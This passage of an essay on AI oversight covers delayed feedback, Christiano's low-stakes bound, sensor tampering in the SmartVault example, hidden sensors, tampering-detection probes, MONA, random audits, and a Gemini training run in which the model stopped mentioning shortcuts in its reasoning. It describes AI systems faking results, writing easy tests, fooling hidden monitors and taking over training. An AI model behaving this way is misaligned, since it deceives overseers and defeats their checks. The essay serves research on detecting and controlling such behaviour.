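In 58 percent of the companies with clawbacks, manipulation shifted from estimates to spending cuts, compared with 30 percent of the others. Total manipulation did not fall. Companies that relied more on spending cuts had higher profits and stock returns, but these gains disappeared within about three years. The shift occurred mainly in fast-growing companies and those with many short-term investors, where executives were under the most pressure to meet earnings targets.

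The companies chose to adopt the rules, so an unmeasured difference between the groups could explain part of the result. *Clawbacks and Earnings Management* supports the result with a theoretical model in which stronger clawbacks can shift manipulation from one form to another. They can even cause manipulation by managers who would have had no reason for it under a weaker rule.

The penalty did make false estimates less common, and a company that cuts research to raise this year's profit has at least reported that profit accurately. In Stein's model, investors expect such cuts and allow for them. But the executives still wanted to make the company look healthier than it was, and their new method may have done more damage than the old one.

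Chan and colleagues also cite a more troubling explanation for the fall in misstatements. A clawback applies only after a company corrects its accounts, so executives who fear losing their pay have a reason not to disclose errors. In the discovery condition, raising L can lower d if the people who would be penalized help decide what is disclosed.

### Slow answers and uncertain blame

Leaded gasoline made engines run more smoothly, and laboratory tests did not reveal the damage it would do. Wentworth points out that revealing it would have taken a large-scale test lasting decades, which is in effect what happened. Composer's users, by contrast, usually react within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect reactions to become less frequent but more informative as the model takes on longer tasks.

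Even when the outcome is known, someone still has to work out which choices caused it. A task might have 20 steps, with two choices at each step and only one sequence that succeeds. A system that chose at random and learned only whether it had succeeded would need about a million attempts on average to find that sequence. If someone marked each choice right or wrong, one attempt would be enough to reveal it. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, training on final outcomes alone may need exponentially many rewards to improve much on the original model.

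Luck adds to the difficulty, because a sound investment can fail in a crash. Turtel and colleagues reduced this problem by sampling four forecasts of each event and rewarding each one relative to their average. All four faced the same outcome, so a surprising event did not lower the reward for all of them. Developers could do the same with advice in a simulation, but in reality they can't build four versions of a factory in the same town and compare them after ten years.

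The feedback may also be out of date by the time it arrives. Cursor keeps its training cycle short partly so that the feedback concerns the model it is training. After a three-year wait, the feedback would concern a model that the company had replaced many times. By the time developers learned how to prevent the old model's frauds, the new one might already have found others.

### When late correction is enough

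In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano describes conditions under which slow correction would do little harm. Any small number of decisions must have low stakes, and the AI systems must be unable to corrupt the training process or seize control before developers can retrain them. The systems will still make mistakes in new situations, but developers can keep training them on those situations until their behavior improves.

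He proposes a mathematical goal for this setting. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The AI should do no worse in total than a well-aligned system by more than roughly

ρk√T.

Suppose no decision can cost more than $10 and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions. Ignoring a constant factor, the limit on the total loss is $1 million for a million decisions, or $1 each. For 100 million decisions it is $10 million, or 10 cents each, so the limit on the average loss shrinks as the system keeps learning. If feedback took a hundred times as long, the limit for a million decisions would be $100 each, which is useless because no decision can cost more than $10.

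Christiano can derive such a limit only for simpler kinds of learning problems, but he expects something similar to hold for neural networks. His argument also starts by assuming that developers can measure how good each decision really was. He acknowledges that they can't, partly because some of the evidence takes years to arrive. If nobody ever learns that a result was fake, retraining will reinforce it no matter how low the stakes are.

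One commenter on the post now thinks that existing techniques have mostly solved the low-stakes problem. This is most plausible for work like Composer's, where users soon find out whether the code runs. But Christiano himself warned that a world of low-stakes decisions could still go badly wrong through thousands of small steps, none of which people understood well enough to object to.

Some decisions can't be low-stakes, because a single one could do permanent harm. The discovery condition depends on someone still being able to impose the penalty, which won't be possible if the system has taken control of its own training or killed the people who oversee it. For such decisions, people have to judge the plan before anyone carries it out. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could put great effort into these judgments, using prediction markets or whole research projects. Forecasting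 models trained on past events could help too, but the plans that most need checking may be the ones that least resemble their training data.

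## Can more sensors and richer feedback close the blind spots?

Some plans are too dangerous to judge by their results, and even a minor fake does less harm if someone catches it before it earns a reward. Evaluators could catch more fakes in time if they saw more of the situation. Developers can give evaluators more sensors and collect feedback on each step of the work as well as on the final result.

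Suppose the SmartVault has a camera, a scale under the diamond and a detector for broken glass. When a plan fails to protect the diamond, each sensor has a 10 percent chance of missing the theft. If the sensors fail independently, all three will miss it 0.1 percent of the time. But they may share a weakness, such as a single computer that collects all their readings. If 2 percent of failed plans corrupt that computer, the chance that all three miss the theft becomes

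0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³,

or about 2.1 percent.

| Number of sensors | Chance that all miss the theft if they fail independently | Chance with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 2.0% |

Going from three sensors to six makes an undetected theft a thousand times less likely if the sensors are independent, but makes almost no difference if they share the weakness.

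A search makes the shared weakness matter more, because it keeps only the plans that satisfy every sensor. If 1 percent of all plans protect the diamond, about 9 percent of the plans that satisfy three independent sensors are fakes. With the shared weakness, about two thirds are fakes, and nearly all of those corrupt the computer. Corrupting the computer raises a failed plan's chance of passing from 0.1 percent to 100 percent, so a search that learns which features lead to good readings would soon favor plans that do it. Engineers could give each sensor its own computer, but only if they realized that sharing one was a problem.

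Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on sensors. They want a method that works even in the worst case, and sensors may stop working against sophisticated systems that carry out complex plans. They also say it seems dangerous and unstable to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

The worst case is a poor guide to how well sensors will work in practice. If an AI system runs a power plant, most of the likely failures are concrete and show up quickly, so a good set of meters might catch nearly all of them. The worry about instability applies even while the sensors work. More sensors also won't help an evaluator who has the relevant facts but doesn't understand them.

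### Sensors kept out of training

Developers could also install a second set of sensors and never use their readings in training. A system that has learned to look good on camera has no obvious reason to fool a hidden scale as well. The researchers who caught Volkswagen had a similar advantage because they measured the cars' emissions in conditions that the software did not treat as a test.

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked on the SmartVault, described how this could fail. Suppose people look at the hidden readings when they label examples for the reporter, the part of the system that answers questions. The reporter could learn to act as an evaluation simulator, predicting what all the sensors would show and giving the answer a person would reach from those readings. This might take little more computation than predicting one sensor. The system might notice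 the hidden sensors or infer their positions from what people had done before. If it was unsure whether a sensor existed, it could include that sensor's likely reading anyway. The reporter would then give the most favorable answers about plans that fooled the hidden sensors too.

In practice, though, developers control what data a system receives, and the system would have difficulty accounting for a particular sensor that people installed after collecting all of its training data.

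Acting on hidden readings still selects for models that pass the check, but slowly. Suppose half of all training runs produce an honest model, 45 percent produce a deceptive one that the hidden sensors catch, and 5 percent produce a deceptive one that goes undetected. If developers discard every model they catch and start again, they will end up with a deceptive model about 9 percent of the time. If only 5 percent of runs produce an honest model and 5 percent still produce an undetected deceptive one, that rises to 50 percent. Using the hidden readings as a reward would be riskier, because training could then reinforce each successful trick thousands of times in a single run.

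Another proposal was to have a second AI system design an experiment that would reveal tampering after it happened. But an experiment could also plant false evidence of tampering in a room where nothing was wrong. People might trust only short experiments, assuming that revealing real tampering takes fewer steps than faking it. In the center's counterexample, tampering that takes 200 steps can be exposed in 10, but tampering that takes 3,100 steps needs 300. If planting false evidence takes 200 steps, a room with the 3,100-step tampering would look less suspicious than an untouched one.

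### Detecting tampering inside the model

A model that predicts the SmartVault's readings may represent internally whether a plan has corrupted the sensors. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether developers could use this representation to detect faked readings.

The researchers built four datasets, each with several measurements of whether something had happened. In the trusted part of each dataset, the examples are simple and the measurements are always right. In the untrusted part, the measurements sometimes all indicate a success that did not occur. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector that separates real successes from fake ones. They never gave the detector the true outcome of any untrusted example.

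Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Dataset | Measurements | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Three properties of a simulated vault | Is the diamond still there? | Best detectors scored around 0.9 |
| Stories | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | Did the AI in the story meet its profit target? | Best detector beat simple methods but was far from perfect |
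| Text | Whether a rewritten text has three properties | Did the original text meet a certain condition? | Best detector beat simple methods but fell well short of one trained on the truth |
| Programs | Results of test cases | Is the program correct? | No new method beat the simple ones |

The program dataset is closest to a problem developers already have. In one example, a function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first. It passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

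The most successful method overall relied on failed tampering, such as when a thief corrupts one camera but not another and the two disagree. It used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, trained to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones where the measurements disagreed. The probe was then applied to examples where all the measurements indicated success, and it scored 0.93 on the diamond dataset. A second probe, trained to tell trusted successes from untrusted ones, scored 0.91, and a method that retrained the whole model scored 0.89.

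To use a probe, developers have to decide how suspicious a result must be before they reject it. Roger and colleagues used only the spread of the probes' scores to set this threshold, aiming to let 5 percent of fakes through. The two probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 percent. The detectors also worked about as well on kinds of tampering missing from their training data.

The text and program datasets contain no cases where failed tampering leaves strong evidence. This may explain the weaker results, though the researchers are not sure. They also expect such simple methods to fail in some important cases of real tampering.

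Even on the diamond dataset, a score of 0.93 means the fake looked more genuine in 7 out of 100 pairs, and a search would favor those fakes. Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets and never trained a policy to avoid their detectors. A policy that lost reward whenever measurements disagreed would also leave fewer failed attempts for the best detector to learn from. The researchers suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or that developers could train a copy of the model to tamper in a safe setting.

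*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a later method that needs no failed attempts. It starts with examples on which a model is known to behave normally. For each new output, it estimates whether the model relied on the same internal mechanisms as it did on those examples. Corrupting a camera should involve different mechanisms from protecting a diamond, but so might a new, honest way of protecting the diamond. An unfamiliar mechanism therefore justifies investigation but doesn't prove tampering.

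### Feedback on steps

Evaluators can also judge the work as it proceeds. Farquhar and colleagues propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), in which an overseer rewards each step for its expected usefulness.

Judging individual steps is not enough by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for a whole task, so an early step can gain credit for making later rewards easier to get. MONA trains each step to maximize only

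r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. Later rewards never flow back to earlier steps. The researchers prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later rewards, though it still has one to influence the overseer's forecast.

Their third experiment, alongside the blocked camera and the loan applications, had a version of Gemini write ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. The model earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and another if its program passed them. Suppose, for illustration, that its programs pass 60 percent of thorough tests and all of the easy ones.

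| Tests the model writes | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total that ordinary training maximizes | What MONA maximizes when the model writes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Ordinary training favors easy tests, while MONA favors neither easy nor thorough ones. If the overseer gave thorough tests slightly more credit, MONA would favor them, but ordinary training would still favor easy tests unless the extra credit exceeded 0.4.

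The experiment's results largely matched this example. The model trained the ordinary way earned high measured rewards, but its programs did badly on better tests held out of training. The model trained with MONA earned lower measured rewards, but its programs did better on the held-out tests, although both methods used the same feedback on each step. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

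In the loan experiment, an applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70 percent of the time. MONA got about the best score possible without using nationality, while ordinary training scored higher by using it.

In the camera experiment, the researchers added random errors to the overseer's forecasts and varied how many steps ahead the training looked. With worse forecasts, training had to look further ahead for the agent to do the task at all, but this also made the agent more likely to block the camera. Even with large errors, they found an intermediate range of steps where the agent did the task and left the camera alone.

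Because MONA relies on foresight, an agent trained with it can miss brilliant plans that look like mistakes. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, for example, the AI system AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder. People can often recognize a good plan that they couldn't have devised, so an agent trained with MONA could still exceed human ability. But Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, because they think the present risks are too limited to justify the loss.

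The method also doesn't help when a model can deceive in a single step. The model can flatter a user in one reply, or make a program pass its tests by writing the expected answers into the code. Developers therefore have to divide the work into steps small enough to evaluate, which may be hard with a system that can do a lot in one step.

The researchers suggest that a prediction market could produce better forecasts. But traders who noticed a trick would correctly predict that it would earn a high reward, and the overseer might then approve the step without knowing why the traders favored it.

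### A few full checks among many cheap ones

A thorough check can reveal much more than a quick one, but developers can rarely afford to check everything thoroughly. Mallen and Belrose studied how to divide a fixed budget between thorough and quick checks in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024).

They trained a language model to answer yes-or-no questions using two kinds of labels. Correct labels cost an imaginary dollar each. Labels from a much smaller model cost 10 cents each and were often wrong. The larger model trained first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. The table shows the best result for each budget.

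| Budget | Share of labels that were cheap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A mixture of cheap and good labels worked best for medium-sized budgets. The model learned roughly what the task was from the cheap labels, and once adding more of them helped little, a few good labels helped more. Stronger models seemed to need fewer good labels. GPT-4o-mini needed only ten to reach 92 percent accuracy on a different set of questions. That is encouraging for attempts to get a model to report what it already knows.

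The cheap labels contained a small model's ordinary mistakes, which nobody was trying to exploit. But training a policy on cheap checks would reward it for exploiting checkers' predictable mistakes. Full checks help with this only if they cover some of the cases where the cheap checks fail.

Mallen and Belrose also tried using the good labels for the examples where the model's predictions were least certain. This may have helped slightly at the $257 budget, where accuracy rose from 77 to 79 percent, but it made no difference at larger budgets. The method would be poor at finding deception because it would skip convincing fakes, which the model would classify as genuine with high confidence.

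Random audits don't have this weakness, since a convincing fake is as likely to be picked as anything else. Developers can also use them to correct the reward. Let C be the score from a cheap check, F the score from a full check and q the share of results they audit. Every result earns C, and an audited one also earns

(F − C)/q.

The average reward is C + q × (F − C)/q, which equals F. Training on partial checks plus audits therefore rewards the same behavior, on average, as fully checking every result.

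Suppose developers audit 5 percent of results. A fake that scores 1 on the routine check and 0 on the full one earns 1 if they don't audit it and −19 if they do, for an average of zero. A real success always earns 1. This is the same discovery condition as for delayed ground truth, with the penalty set to match the chance of an audit. Auditing has the same drawback, since a policy would produce an average of about 20 fakes before the first penalty. It also fails if the policy can tell which results developers will audit, a problem the Gujarat trial avoided by rechecking plants without warning.

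Audits can also measure how common fakes are. If developers fully check 300 random results and find no fakes, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of results are fake. That may be reassuring for a coding assistant but not for a system that could cause a disaster with one bad plan.

Full checks can also supply information that no amount of less thorough feedback could provide. In the CUDA example, the feedback remained ambiguous even with exact knowledge of what the evaluator believed. Checking whether the assistant had turned on the setting that hides errors could resolve that ambiguity.

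No audit can reveal a fake that would also fool the full check.

### When a model's reasoning affects its reward

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers another source of information. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the figures.

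| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Language about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in its solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggest that shortcuts had become more common, but someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that they had become much rarer. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

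The reasoning was still useful at the end of training, when the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, but rewarding it had made it less reliable. In a comparable run after Google fixed the mistake, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence for both findings is small-scale, and the run that went wrong did not contribute to any model that Google released.

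A model can also leave things out of its reasoning even when it isn't penalized for mentioning them. In one version of their loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it, though its decisions still depended on nationality. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning, and that people didn't know this when it was released because there was no test for it yet.

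Google's accident is a small, clear example of the general problem with adding sources of feedback. Developers could see into a blind spot by reading the model's reasoning, as long as the reasoning did not affect the reward. Once it did, the model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and training favored writing less. Developers can keep the reasoning informative for longer by treating it like a hidden sensor, which they check but never use in the reward.

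### Ten faults that AI researchers reduced

A measure can remain reliable even when AI is trained on it. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI agents reduced ten faults in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents proposed training methods, tested them on public benchmarks and built on whatever scored best.

Several features of the experiment made it hard to raise the scores without improving the model:

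- Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents never saw the test questions.
- The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, compared with 53 percent for an ordinary average. The agents therefore couldn't neglect one measure to improve the others.
- A method failed if it significantly reduced the model's general abilities.
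- A further benchmark for each fault stayed hidden from the agents throughout.

The improvements carried over to the hidden benchmarks except when the agents worked with only one visible benchmark, so the variety of measures seems to have mattered. The researchers then used the hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to test further. Because that choice could favor methods that happened to do well on those benchmarks, the final test used simulated conversations that had played no part in it.

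They also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because each winning AI method was the best of about 150. The people had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. In a separate test, an agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and the trained model scored close to the released model on the same ten faults.

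The researchers monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and excluded the 2.4 percent in which they detected cheating. The monitors may have missed some, but undetected cheating could not easily explain improvements on hidden benchmarks and in new conversations.

These results show that developers can optimize hard against imperfect measures and get real improvements, at least when they have several measures and keep others in reserve. In Google's accident, the model could reduce its penalty by changing what it wrote about its behavior, whereas the benchmarks mostly scored the behavior itself, on questions where the researchers could recognize a bad answer.

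Many of the hardest judgments can't be checked this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise. Even if no AI system sabotages the work, it could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving everyone wrongly confident that the next model is safe. A hidden benchmark can expose a method that only appears to reduce sycophancy, but nobody has a comparable benchmark for checking safety arguments about a much more capable model.
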